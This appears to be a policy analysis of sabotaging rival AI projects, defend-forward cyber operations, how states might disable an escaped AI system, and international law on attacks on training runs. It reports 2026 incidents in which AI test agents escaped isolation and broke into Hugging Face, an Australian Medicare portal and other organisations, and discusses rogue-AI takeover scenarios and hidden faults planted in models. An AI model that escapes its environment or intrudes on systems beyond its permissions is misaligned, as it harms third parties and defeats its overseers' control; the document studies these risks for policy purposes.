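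Delaying AGI through sabotage may not ease tensions either. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable by bringing clarity sooner. If so, sabotage would prolong the most uncertain period. For anyone worried about loss of control, the drawback of faster development is that it leaves developers less time for the safety work they need to do.

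### How the threat could make projects less safe

A developer that fears sabotage will try to protect itself, and some forms of protection could make its AI more dangerous. The best evidence comes from nuclear programmes, where fortification and secrecy are well-documented responses to attack or the fear of it. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, and Iraq began a covert weapons programme after Israel bombed Osirak, although both countries also had other reasons to hide what they were doing.

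For AI, the only evidence so far is advice from analysts. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could reject MAIM by threatening massive retaliation for sabotage, hardening its projects and making them hard for an enemy to understand. They admit that this is risky but do not think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. Two analysts focused on the United States thus responded to a proposal for mutual exposure with a plan for secrecy, which suggests that officials might do the same.

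There is also some evidence that sabotage can make a state hurry. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, and Iran blamed Israel. Two days later, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, up from 20% and much closer to the roughly 90% used in weapons. Iran was negotiating over sanctions at the time, so it may also have wanted leverage.

Nobody has shown that the threat of sabotage would make an AI developer speed up, but there are reasons to fear it. A company that expected an attack once its model reached a certain level could cut earlier tests to save time. Tan describes a related danger at the end of a race, when a lagging state that learns its rival is nearly ready may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Better monitoring would calm both sides while neither was close, but would start a rush once one was.

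Sabotage could also reduce outside scrutiny. An AI developer under threat might turn away independent testers and foreign researchers in case one of them was a spy. This is conjecture, but Iran responded to the American strikes on its nuclear sites in a similar way. In July 2025, weeks after the strikes, it brought in a law suspending cooperation with international inspectors, which counts against the hope that sabotage will lead to inspections.

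The effect of dispersal is the most speculative. Spreading a project over many sites would make it harder to destroy, but it would also give more people access to the weights and create more places from which a model could escape. A developer that protected each site well might avoid most of the added risk.

Some protection would improve safety. The controls that keep foreign hackers away from a model's weights also make it harder for criminals to steal them, and may help to contain the model. AI companies already keep much of their work secret for commercial reasons, so MAIM would not be responsible for all future secrecy.

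Pressure can also restrain a state without driving its whole programme underground. In 2007, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had stopped designing a nuclear weapon in autumn 2003 but had kept developing enrichment. This resembles what Hendrycks and Khoja hope for, since Iran gave up the most alarming activity and kept a less alarming one. But the agencies attributed the halt to international scrutiny and pressure after the exposure of Iran's secret nuclear work, not to sabotage.

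### Protecting projects instead of threatening them

Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary against MAIM, wants each of the two powers to limit its most alarming AI work, reassure the other about its intentions, and make its own AI industry hard to cripple. A government that knew it could survive an attack would have less reason to strike first on a doubtful report.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy centered on making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, both to deter conflict and to keep an attack from disrupting American progress. They see danger in the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The strategy's name recalls the nuclear idea of riding out an attack. A country whose missile submarines will survive a first strike does not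 have to launch at the first warning.

MAIM and Rideout draw on different parts of Cold War history. Hendrycks and his co-authors take the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as their model, under which the superpowers left most of their territory exposed. Frelinger and Mueller look to the developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable, which strategists usually take to include weapons that can survive an attack. Exposed territory and survivable weapons were compatible during the Cold War because each side could destroy the other's cities but not all of its weapons.

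If the owner of an AI data centre might use it to gain total dominance, protecting it resembles building a missile defence and could alarm a rival. If the owner mainly needs it to avoid falling helplessly behind, protecting it resembles putting missiles on submarines and could calm both sides. The same data centre might serve both purposes, and the rival would have to guess which mattered more.

Resilience deals better with the risk of war than with the risk of losing control. A well-protected developer has less reason to panic, but it can also be reckless without fearing that anyone will stop it. Mazarr's call for restraint is meant to address this second risk. But the United States could protect its data centres on its own, while mutual restraint would need China's cooperation. Resilience might therefore come first and leave two well-defended projects still racing.

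## What does the record of defend-forward cyber operations show?

States have broken into each other's computers for decades, and the US military has openly followed its defend-forward doctrine since 2018. Most victims of these operations have tolerated them or responded with cyber operations of their own. Supporters of offensive capability can fairly ask why a rival would react differently when the target is an AI project.

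### From deterrence to constant contact

In 2015 the Pentagon wanted its forces to "be prepared to defend" the country in cyberspace. War on the Rocks' *Defending Forward* (2018) points out that the next strategy dropped "be prepared" and ordered them to act. Cyber Command had already set out the new approach in a paper it released on 23 March 2018, according to the National Security Archive (2018). In September the Department of Defense (2018) made this approach policy, promising to "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", even where that activity fell short of armed conflict.

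The public summary does not define "defending forward", as Lawfare noted at the time. In practice, American teams have searched allies' networks at their invitation and published hackers' tools so that others could block them. They have also shut down servers abroad, the only one of these activities that resembles sabotage.

The political scientists Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett worked out much of the theory, called persistent engagement, and Cyber Command consulted Harknett on its new approach. They argue that, unlike armies separated by a border, rivals on connected networks are always within reach of each other. New weaknesses appear every day, so a state that waits lets its rival choose when and where to attack. Threats of punishment do little to deter a rival that carries out thousands of small intrusions, because hardly any of them are worth a war. They conclude that the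 state should stay in constant contact with hostile hackers and disrupt them where they work.

Fischerkeller and Harknett expect this contact to teach both sides some limits, as each tests what the other will accept. A government learns, for example, that stealing files brings a protest and perhaps sanctions, while killing people would bring a far harsher response. Fischerkeller and Harknett call the result "agreed competition", although there is no formal agreement.

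Defend forward is an awkward precedent for MAIM, because it grew out of doubts that deterrence works in cyberspace. The White House's *National Cyber Strategy* (2018) still aimed to deter malicious actors and punish them if necessary. But in March 2026 four former NSA directors said that the United States had not achieved deterrence, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026). One of them, Keith Alexander, still thinks that deterrence is impossible without offensive capability. The record since 2018 can therefore show whether states tolerate disruption, but it offers little support for the idea that being ready to disrupt a rival makes it hold back.

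The current American strategy, *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (White House, 2026), uses stronger language, promising to use the government's full range of offensive and defensive operations and to give companies incentives to disrupt hostile networks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier policy. But the role of companies has since grown. In August 2026, President Trump announced that federal law enforcement could work with private firms on offensive strikes against foreign hackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out 'Aggressive, Anticipatory' Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026).

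The Pentagon last issued a department-wide cyber strategy in 2023, according to The Record. DiMolfetta wrote in early September that officials had previewed a successor with more emphasis on offensive operations and AI (*Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*, 2026).

Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, said in September that requests for cyber operations far exceeded what U.S. forces could carry out (Otto (2026), in *Pentagon cyber chief*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran* (2026) expresses doubt that Cyber Command can support a war and speed up its separate disruption campaigns at the same time. Any campaign against an AI project would need some of the same scarce people.

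### What the operations achieved

Cyber Command's best-known early operation was against the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran fake social media accounts to influence American politics. Cyber Command wanted to keep the company quiet during the midterm elections of November 2018. The Washington Post reported that it cut off the company's internet access on election day and for about a day afterwards, while officials counted votes. Trump confirmed the attack in 2020. A Russian news site linked to the company said that the company had lost some server drives but that the attack had failed. There was no known retaliation.

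The operation brought a day or two of quiet, which may have been all its planners wanted, but it did not end Russian interference. In March 2020 Facebook removed a network of accounts that people in Ghana and Nigeria were running on behalf of individuals linked to the company. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth again directed Cyber Command to counter foreign interference in American elections (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth Issues Memo to Counter Foreign Threats to Elections* (2026)).

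In June 2019 Iran shot down an American drone. Trump called off an air strike, and Cyber Command attacked Iranian military computers instead. Officials leaked the operation but never formally confirmed it, as Al Jazeera's *سلاح أمريكا السري الذي عطل دفاعات إيران* (2026) recounts. According to The New York Times, the attack wiped a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to plan attacks on oil tankers, and Iran was still trying to recover the data about two months later. Iran did not visibly retaliate for the cyberattack, but shipping was still in danger. That July Iran seized a British-flagged tanker, probably because Britain had seized an Iranian one. The American operation is the clearest case of a government choosing a cyberattack in place of bombs, the substitution that Hendrycks and his co-authors hope for.

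Trickbot was a network of at least a million infected computers that a Russian-speaking criminal gang used to spread ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. American officials feared the network could disrupt the 2020 election. Officials told The Washington Post that Cyber Command twice cut the infected machines off from the gang's servers that September and October. By 18 October, Microsoft, acting separately under a court order, had disabled 120 of the 128 servers it had identified.

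Ten days later, American agencies warned hospitals of an imminent wave of ransomware and named Trickbot as one of the tools. Leaked messages later showed gang members planning attacks on American hospitals that month. The motive may have been revenge, but hospitals were also profitable targets because they could not easily wait to restore their systems. The gang kept rebuilding the network and did not shut it down until early 2022, more than a year after Microsoft took the count that looked like a near-total success.

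The operations of 2025 and 2026 were different because they accompanied physical attacks. American cyber forces reportedly disrupted Iranian air defences before the bombing of nuclear sites in June 2025, and the government kept their role secret for eight months, according to Al Jazeera. In March 2026, by contrast, General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, told the press that Cyber Command had been among the "first-movers" in the new war on Iran, disrupting communications and sensors. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* describes a pattern in Venezuela and Ukraine in which cyber operations matter most at the start of a campaign, and notes that retaliatory cyber activity had already begun. Because the war also involved missiles, nobody can say how much of the retaliation was for the cyberattacks.

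This pattern could make AI sabotage more dangerous. A government that has twice seen the United States follow cyberattacks with bombing has reason to wonder whether bombing will also follow a cyberattack on its largest data centre, even if the attackers chose a cyber operation to avoid using force.

These cases are also a small sample, and possibly a flattering one, because officials have more reason to leak a success than a failure. The Department of Defense's *DoD 2023 Cyber Strategy Summary* (2023) says that the department had conducted "a significant number" of defend-forward operations since 2018. General Paul Nakasone, who then led Cyber Command, told the Senate in 2021 that the command had run more than two dozen to protect the 2020 election alone.

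### How often do cyber operations escalate?

Larger datasets show a broadly similar pattern. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness counted publicly known cyber incidents between states from 2001 to 2011 and found that only 20 of 126 pairs of active rivals had used cyberattacks against each other, mostly mild ones. A later version of the data covers 272 operations between rivals from 2000 to 2016, none of which started a war. In an intermediate version, which Valeriano and Maness analysed with Benjamin Jensen, roughly one operation in twenty produced a political concession, which gives little reason to expect that sabotage would bring a rival to the negotiating table.

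None of the 272 operations started a war, which is reassuring, but the risk could still be as high as about 1.1% per operation. This comes from a standard rule of thumb: if an event has not happened in n independent trials, the upper limit on its probability per trial is about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. At a 1.1% risk per operation, a campaign of 20 operations would have about a 20% chance of starting a war. The true risk for ordinary cyber operations is probably far lower, but the data alone cannot rule out 1.1%.

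Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan explain the lack of escalation partly by the limits of cyber weapons. An attacker needs time to gain access, can seldom be sure of the effect, and may lose the access by using it, so a state that wants to retaliate hard and immediately often has nothing suitable ready. Secrecy also helps, because a government that has not admitted to being attacked is under less public pressure to respond. Both reasons would apply to many AI targets, but a state that followed the advice to stockpile attacks on AI projects would be deliberately removing the first.

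Experiments suggest that people also react less strongly to an attack simply because it is a cyberattack. In a survey experiment by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against other kinds of attack that did the same damage. Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel news reports of cyber or conventional terrorist attacks, and found strong support for retaliating against cyberattacks only when they killed somebody. Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin found in another survey experiment that certainty about who was responsible mattered more than whether the attack was cyber or physical.

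Quiet sabotage of a training run should do well by all these measures, because it kills nobody and may be hard to trace. But the respondents were members of the public reacting to damage. None of these experiments tested how they would react to losing a contest their leaders had called decisive.

In the most relevant war game, Schneider and her co-authors had 580 players handle a crisis, and varied whether each side could hack the other's nuclear command systems and whether its own were vulnerable. Players who feared that their systems were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, but they became more willing to automate nuclear decisions or delegate them to lower commanders. Confidence in a cyberweapon led the players who held one towards more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Having the means to disable an enemy's prized asset may therefore be more destabilising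 than fearing that the enemy has them.

Critics of the record mainly object that governments choose which operations to attempt. If governments avoid the ones likely to start a war, the record will contain mostly safe operations and provide little evidence about the risk of the others. A study by Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov supports the suspicion that the stakes have been modest. They compared more than 1,800 cyberattacks in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016 with the fighting on the ground and found hardly any effect of one on the other.

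In *Triggering the New Forever War, in Cyberspace*, Healey agreed with Cyber Command's 2018 diagnosis of the situation but feared that its strategy could trigger an endless conflict. In 2020 he and the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that cyber operations can reduce tension between states in calm periods but push them towards war in an acute crisis. Buchanan, another early commentator on the 2018 strategy, had already written a book, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, about the danger that a rival will mistake defensive spying for preparation to attack.

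Cyber operations have also drawn at least one physical response. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers had been using. The two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, which fits Healey and Jervis's argument better than the idea of a fixed barrier between cyberattacks and bombs.

### Would rivals tolerate attacks on AI developers?

"Source" in the 2018 policy means the source of malicious cyber activity, such as a hacker's server. Training a model is not malicious cyber activity, so attacking a company because of what its model might later do would extend defend forward into something closer to preventive attack. The table compares the targets.

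| | Hackers, trolls and botnets | A frontier AI project |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner loses | Servers and tools that are fairly cheap to replace | Months of work and perhaps billions of dollars |
| Who suffers with the owner | Few people outside the operation | Investors, customers and the armed forces |
| What the victim's government may fear | More disruption | Lasting inferiority |
| What the attacker must keep doing | Disrupt the group again when it returns | Get back into a project that is now on its guard |

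States have attacked prized assets before, though, which is the best argument that AI sabotage would stay below the level of war. Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with missiles. American officials blamed Iranian hackers for later attacks that wiped tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012 and disrupted American banks' websites, and many analysts see these as retaliation for Stuxnet. In 2014 North Korea wrecked much of the computer network of Sony Pictures, a private company on American soil, and the United States publicly responded with sanctions.

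China has shown similar restraint. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security publicly accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which supplies the time signal for China's communications, finance and power networks. The ministry warned of the potential damage but announced no retaliation. In January 2025 the AI developer DeepSeek had limited new registrations because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks, which Chinese state media said came from American internet addresses. The incident passed without a crisis, although the addresses do not establish who the attackers were, and the attacks disrupted a public service rather than a training run.

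So history gives some support to Stokes, the CNAS analyst who thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. One quiet operation against one developer would most likely bring accusations, sanctions and a cyberattack in return. The retaliation might still be damaging. After Stuxnet, it seems to have hit companies uninvolved in the original attack, and American AI developers would be obvious targets.

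But a state trying to prevent superintelligence could not stop at one operation, and its rival might value the target far more than Sony or even a uranium plant. Iran could rebuild its centrifuges and be roughly where it had been. A government that believes in a decisive first-mover advantage may think that a six-month delay would mean losing everything. That belief would end the tolerance of such operations, and it is also the reason a government would consider sabotage. Those who think AI will be an ordinary technology have good reason to expect restraint, but they also have little reason to sabotage a rival.

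Governments have also begun to say that they will defend AI infrastructure. In its 2026 cyber strategy, the Trump administration promises to secure the "data, infrastructure, and models" behind American leadership in AI, and lists data centres among the critical infrastructure to harden. Its 2025 AI Action Plan calls for data centres that can resist attacks by the most capable states, at least where they serve the military and intelligence agencies. On cyber threats in general, the administration says in the 2026 strategy that it "will not confine our responses to the 'cyber' realm". A Chinese planner would have to allow for a response outside cyberspace, although the strategy doesn't threaten war over a training run.

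Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and in November 2025 the government introduced a bill that would regulate the security of the larger ones. China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to commit the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to monitoring AI risks more closely. The amendment does not threaten anyone who attacks the industry. Iran threatened the Stargate site in the Emirates by name. No American, British or Chinese official appears to have made a similar public threat against a particular foreign AI developer.

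The United States and the other members of a UN expert group have also endorsed a voluntary rule against damaging civilian critical infrastructure in peacetime, and the Pentagon repeated that rule in its 2018 strategy. If the United States treats its own data centres as critical infrastructure, it would find it harder to explain why the rule does not protect China's.

In Fischerkeller and Harknett's theory, states develop tacit limits through repeated contact, but the United States and China are not known to have sabotaged each other's frontier training runs. They could learn what the other side would accept through years of small operations, some of which would go wrong. That might be possible if they began while the stakes were still modest, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest with their gradual interference. It would be much harder if the first serious operation came during an intelligence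 recursion, when each side might have only weeks to guess the other's limits.

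## Are offensive tools needed to disable an AI system that has escaped control?

A state that sabotages a rival's AI project is trying to prevent a dangerous system from being built. Another argument for offensive capability applies when prevention has failed and an AI system is running on machines that its owner cannot or will not shut down. Some state must then be able to reach those machines. If the system is copying itself, there may be no time to negotiate for access, and a government that had never learned to break into foreign computers would be unable to intervene.

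This argument doesn't depend on deterring anyone, so most objections to MAIM don't apply to it. Its weakness is the assumption that nobody with lawful access to the machines will help disable the AI system.

### Who could agree to a shutdown

| Situation | Who can stop the system | Does it take an offensive tool? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner of the machines cooperates | The owner, or the cloud company that rents them out | No |
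| The owner refuses, but the host state cooperates | Police or regulators, who can seize the machines or have the power cut | No |
| The host state refuses | Only an outsider acting without permission | Yes, if persuasion fails |
| Nobody knows where the system is running | Nobody, until someone finds it | Yes, if waiting to find every machine is too dangerous |

A host state that overrides an unwilling owner is using ordinary police powers on its own territory. Offensive capability against another country is necessary only when the host state refuses to act or the system's location is unknown.

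An escaped system with many copies could be in all four situations at once. Even then, cooperative owners and states could shut down their share of the copies, which would leave the system with less computing power.

The size of frontier models makes them hard to run undetected. A two-terabyte model fits on a single hard drive, but running it takes at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most machines like that are in commercial data centres, which bill someone for their use. A smaller or compressed model could run undetected in many more places, but it would probably be less capable.

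A host state might refuse because it does not believe the accusation, or because the system belongs to its own government and it hopes to regain control. It might also suspect that the foreign state invented the emergency as a pretext for destroying a successful project. A foreign state that attacked anyway would need to be very sure of its evidence and would have to defend the attack under international law, perhaps by pleading necessity.

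### Who stopped the agents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts its security alerts. It removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it still did not know whose model was responsible.

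According to OpenAI, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI investigated an alert about its own network on 19 July and connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, when the two companies compared the credentials the intruder had taken. OpenAI then stopped the tests. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the hacking, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which it had overlooked.

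So the victim evicted the agents and the owner switched them off. OpenAI was delayed because it failed to see what was happening. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

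Hugging Face lacked a defensive tool in this emergency. It wanted to use leading commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers.

Australia learned of its case months after it happened. In June, OpenAI agents got into a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this in a retrospective review and emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, and that the agency saw the email a day later. By September there was probably nothing left to disable. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might otherwise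 have gone undiscovered (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). The government ordered reviews and is considering a law that would make companies report such incidents. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic later halted its external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

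No government appears to have used force or hacking to end any of these incidents. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security at Meta, said on the ChinaTalk podcast that known precautions, such as tighter isolation and people watching the models, would have prevented the incidents. He added that what keeps models safe today may not be enough in a year.

These incidents are better evidence about present AI systems than about future ones. The OpenAI agents were looking for answers to their test, and the models behind them ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. If a model had copied its own weights to other people's machines before anyone noticed, the copies would have kept running even if OpenAI had switched off its own computers. But a government preparing for another incident like those of 2026 would benefit more from better monitoring and faster notification than from a new way of breaking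 into data centres.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that it "would be an international crisis" if the Hugging Face intruder had been a Chinese company's model. For at least four days after Hugging Face published its account, the public could not rule out that possibility. A government with an offensive tool ready might have felt pressure to use it on the wrong country.

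### Removing code under a court order

Police already delete hostile software from private computers without asking the owners. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed PlugX, spyware that it attributed to hackers working for the Chinese state, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. French police and the security company Sekoia had found a command that made the program delete itself. The FBI checked beforehand that the command did not affect other files, and American judges issued nine warrants. Internet providers told the owners. Other countries could decide whether to clean the machines on their territory.

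Such an operation could serve as a model for removing a rogue AI system where the host state cooperates and the owners are too numerous or too slow to act. It is narrow in scope, a judge can refuse it, and the owners eventually find out. Since December 2016, American judges have been able to authorise a remote search of a computer whose location has been concealed by technical means. If the computer is abroad, however, the other country does not have to recognise the warrant.

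The clean-ups have often been incomplete. In 2021 the FBI removed hackers' back doors from hundreds of American email servers but did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in. Its operation against Volt Typhoon's network of hijacked home and office routers, which became public in January 2024, protected each router from reinfection only until the owner restarted it. Emotet, a large criminal botnet, was back by November 2021, ten months after police from eight countries had seized its servers. The Trickbot gang had also rebuilt after Cyber Command's operation.

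A rogue AI would also be a harder target. PlugX deleted itself because it had a built-in command to do so. A developer cannot reliably build such a command into model weights, because any suitable software can run a copy of them. Removing a copy would require control of the machine holding it, which the AI system might be using to resist. Unlike ordinary botnet software, the AI system might also invent new defences during the removal.

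### When the system could be anywhere

The hardest case is a system that has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the continuity of government. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, by RAND physical scientist Vermeer (2025), examines how the United States could respond alone, at short notice and with global reach. It covers nuclear explosions in space, an internet shutdown, and AI tools that fight the rogue system.

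| Option | Mechanism | Likely reach | Collateral damage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude nuclear explosions | An electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground | Strong over about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion | Power grids and communications, and perhaps nuclear retaliation | Probably not viable |
| Halting internet routing | The biggest network operators withdraw the routes that connect networks | Nearly the whole internet, if almost all of them take part | Finance, industry, public safety, military communications | Perhaps feasible for a time, but a capable AI might find other routes |
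| Shutting down the root name servers | Computers can no longer turn website names into numerical addresses | Most look-ups fail after about a day | Much the same | More tractable, but an AI might use the addresses directly |
| Disconnecting exchanges and undersea cables | Data loses its main physical paths | Most traffic, if the top 10 to 20 exchanges and key cables go | Much the same, with some regions cut off entirely | Would slow traffic but not stop it |
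| "Digital vermin" | Self-copying programs use up the computing power the rogue AI needs | Any machine they can enter | Slower machines for everyone, and programs that may be hard to recall | Speculative |
| "Hunter/killer AI" | Another AI system finds the rogue one and removes it | Any machine it can enter | A second system that might escape control | Speculative |

The nuclear option fails partly because it would take too many explosions. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong electromagnetic pulse would take about 150, spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover between them. A metal-clad building without windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The explosions would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers. If the AI survived on backups or shielded robots, people would have crippled the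 power and communications they needed to fight it.

An internet shutdown would contain the rogue system without removing it, and people would then have to organise the removal without the internet. The most tractable way to shut it down depends largely on cooperation from the twelve organisations that operate the root name servers. Nine are based in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The US government could give orders to some of them and ask its allies for help with the rest, so even a global shutdown might not require hacking.

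Vermeer considers the AI tools more likely to work than the other options, and both need advanced offensive cyber capabilities. He reasons that if a rogue AI has such capabilities, somebody could probably build a tool that has them too. Controlling such a tool is difficult because strict limits may cause it to lose to an opponent that has none, but without limits it may become the next emergency. It would have one advantage, since its makers could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue system might have to rely on stolen machines for computing power.

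The study gives some support to the argument for offensive tools, because its most promising option is an offensive tool. But nobody is known to have built a working hunter, and Vermeer stresses prevention and advance planning with other countries. He also left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks would usually be better when the target is known. So his pessimism does not apply to a single rogue system in an identified building in a country whose government refuses to help. Several armed forces could already attack that building or its power supply, if their governments accepted the risk of war.

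### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND simulated a similar emergency with people who might have to manage one. The Robot Insurgency exercise, part of its Infinite Potential series, opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities across the United States that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants play the president's senior security advisers and do not know who is responsible. A week later in the game, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

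RAND ran the exercise four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that would call for preparing against a Chinese move on Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time, so their most urgent request was for a quick way to identify the attacker.

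In every run, the players wanted to counterattack once they knew the attacker was an AI, but they did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then because the agents had spread so far.

The players asked for a means of counterattack, but most of their other requests were for defence or cooperation. They wanted to be able to work with manufacturers and operators, some of them foreign, to shut down particular robots and infrastructure. They also wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI model within days, communications that the agents had not compromised, and backups for finance, food and health care. Players in all four runs thought cooperation with China would be vital, and RAND lists a back channel to Beijing among the capabilities to build in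 advance. Some measures made sense whoever the attacker was, such as hardening military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

The exercise cannot show how likely such an emergency is, because its designers wrote the loss of control into the scenario. It also did not test whether any counterattack would have worked. Its most useful evidence is that the players at first mistook a rogue AI attack for the work of a hostile state and considered military action against one. Similarly, if American hackers entered a Chinese data centre to delete a rogue model during those first days, Chinese officials would probably take it for the next wave of an American attack.

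### Could governments keep such tools for emergencies?

A tool that finds and deletes a model on foreign computers would work just as well on a model that is doing what its owner wants. Its designers could make it check for the weights of a particular escaped model before acting. The check would prevent some accidents, although the weights of a model that had retrained itself might no longer match. It would do little to stop the government that owned the tool from specifying a rival's model instead, if its spies had learned enough to identify that model.

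Several states could each hold part of the key needed to launch the tool, much like the joint off-switches that Hendrycks and his co-authors mention. This would restrain casual use. But every keyholder could also block an attack on a rogue system in its own country, even though the tool exists to disable such systems. And the engineers who built it would know how to build another without the lock.

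Access is even harder to reserve for emergencies. To act within hours in a country that refuses to help, hackers would probably need to be inside its data centres already, perhaps through secret software flaws. A country that discovered this access would be in the same position as the American utilities that found Volt Typhoon, and would have no reason to believe the hackers were there only in case an AI escaped.

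A tool that spreads by itself could go wrong even if the government using it had honest intentions. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, destructive software aimed at Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping line Maersk and the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion. A hunter/killer AI would have to spread more widely than NotPetya did and adapt as it spread.

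The safeguards on botnet operations do not transfer well either. They work because an independent judge can refuse a police request, and because nobody has a legitimate use for spyware on a stranger's computer. In a secret operation abroad, the government would be judging its own evidence, and another country's economy might depend on the target.

Tools that work only with consent are easier to confine. Governments and cloud companies could agree in advance whom to call and what evidence is enough to suspend an account, and practise cutting the power to a large data centre. These arrangements carry some risk, since a hacker might misuse a shutdown switch, and players in two of the RAND runs worried about security and civil rights. But they do not require anyone to hide in a rival's network beforehand.

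A host government could still refuse to cooperate, and no procedure based on consent can deal with that. States that want a last resort already have armed forces and general hacking units, and no reliable tool yet exists to stockpile against a system hidden in unknown places. A special arsenal would also make refusal more likely. A government warned by a foreign power that one of its AI systems has escaped must decide quickly whether to believe the warning, and it will be slower to believe it if it knows that power is preparing attacks on its AI projects.

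## What does international law allow against a private AI developer abroad?

Suppose state A secretly corrupts a training run at a private company in state B. The attack hurts nobody and breaks no machine, but the company spends months producing a poor model. No treaty deals specifically with attacks on training runs, so lawyers would judge the operation by three general rules: respect for sovereignty, the ban on intervention and the ban on force. These rules protect B rather than the company. If A breaks one of them, it needs a justification that international law recognises.

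### Sovereignty

A state has authority over its own territory, including the computers on it. Governments accept this principle but disagree about whether hacking a foreign computer is enough to violate international law. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts their positions and applies them to AI training.

France and the African Union take the strictest view: any unauthorised access by a foreign state is a breach. On that view, A broke the law when it entered the company's network. Most Western governments are closer to the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study by legal experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre. These governments look for physical damage, loss of functionality, or interference with a governmental function such as running elections. Britain does not accept that international law yet contains a separate rule of sovereignty in cyberspace, and relies instead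 on the ban on intervention. The United States has avoided taking a clear position. Both countries have powerful hacking agencies that a strict rule would constrain.

It is unclear whether corrupting a training run is a breach under the Tallinn test, because the chips work normally and the run still produces a model. B could argue that a model with a hidden fault is impaired from the start, but Kurosaki points out that B could not prove this until the fault appeared, perhaps years later. A crude attack that disabled the company's systems would be easier to call a breach. A therefore has a reason to prefer hidden faults, which are also more dangerous if the company uses the model.

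Kurosaki thinks the law is moving towards the French and African view, and that AI will speed this up because countries with valuable models have more to protect. The African Union's position represents 55 states, which is considerable support. But he acknowledges that a majority vote does not decide unwritten international law, which depends on what states consistently do and accept as law. Not all smaller countries take the strict view. In July 2026 Costa Rica, where ransomware had crippled government services four years earlier, used the Tallinn criteria to describe which operations could matter legally, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

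### Intervention and force

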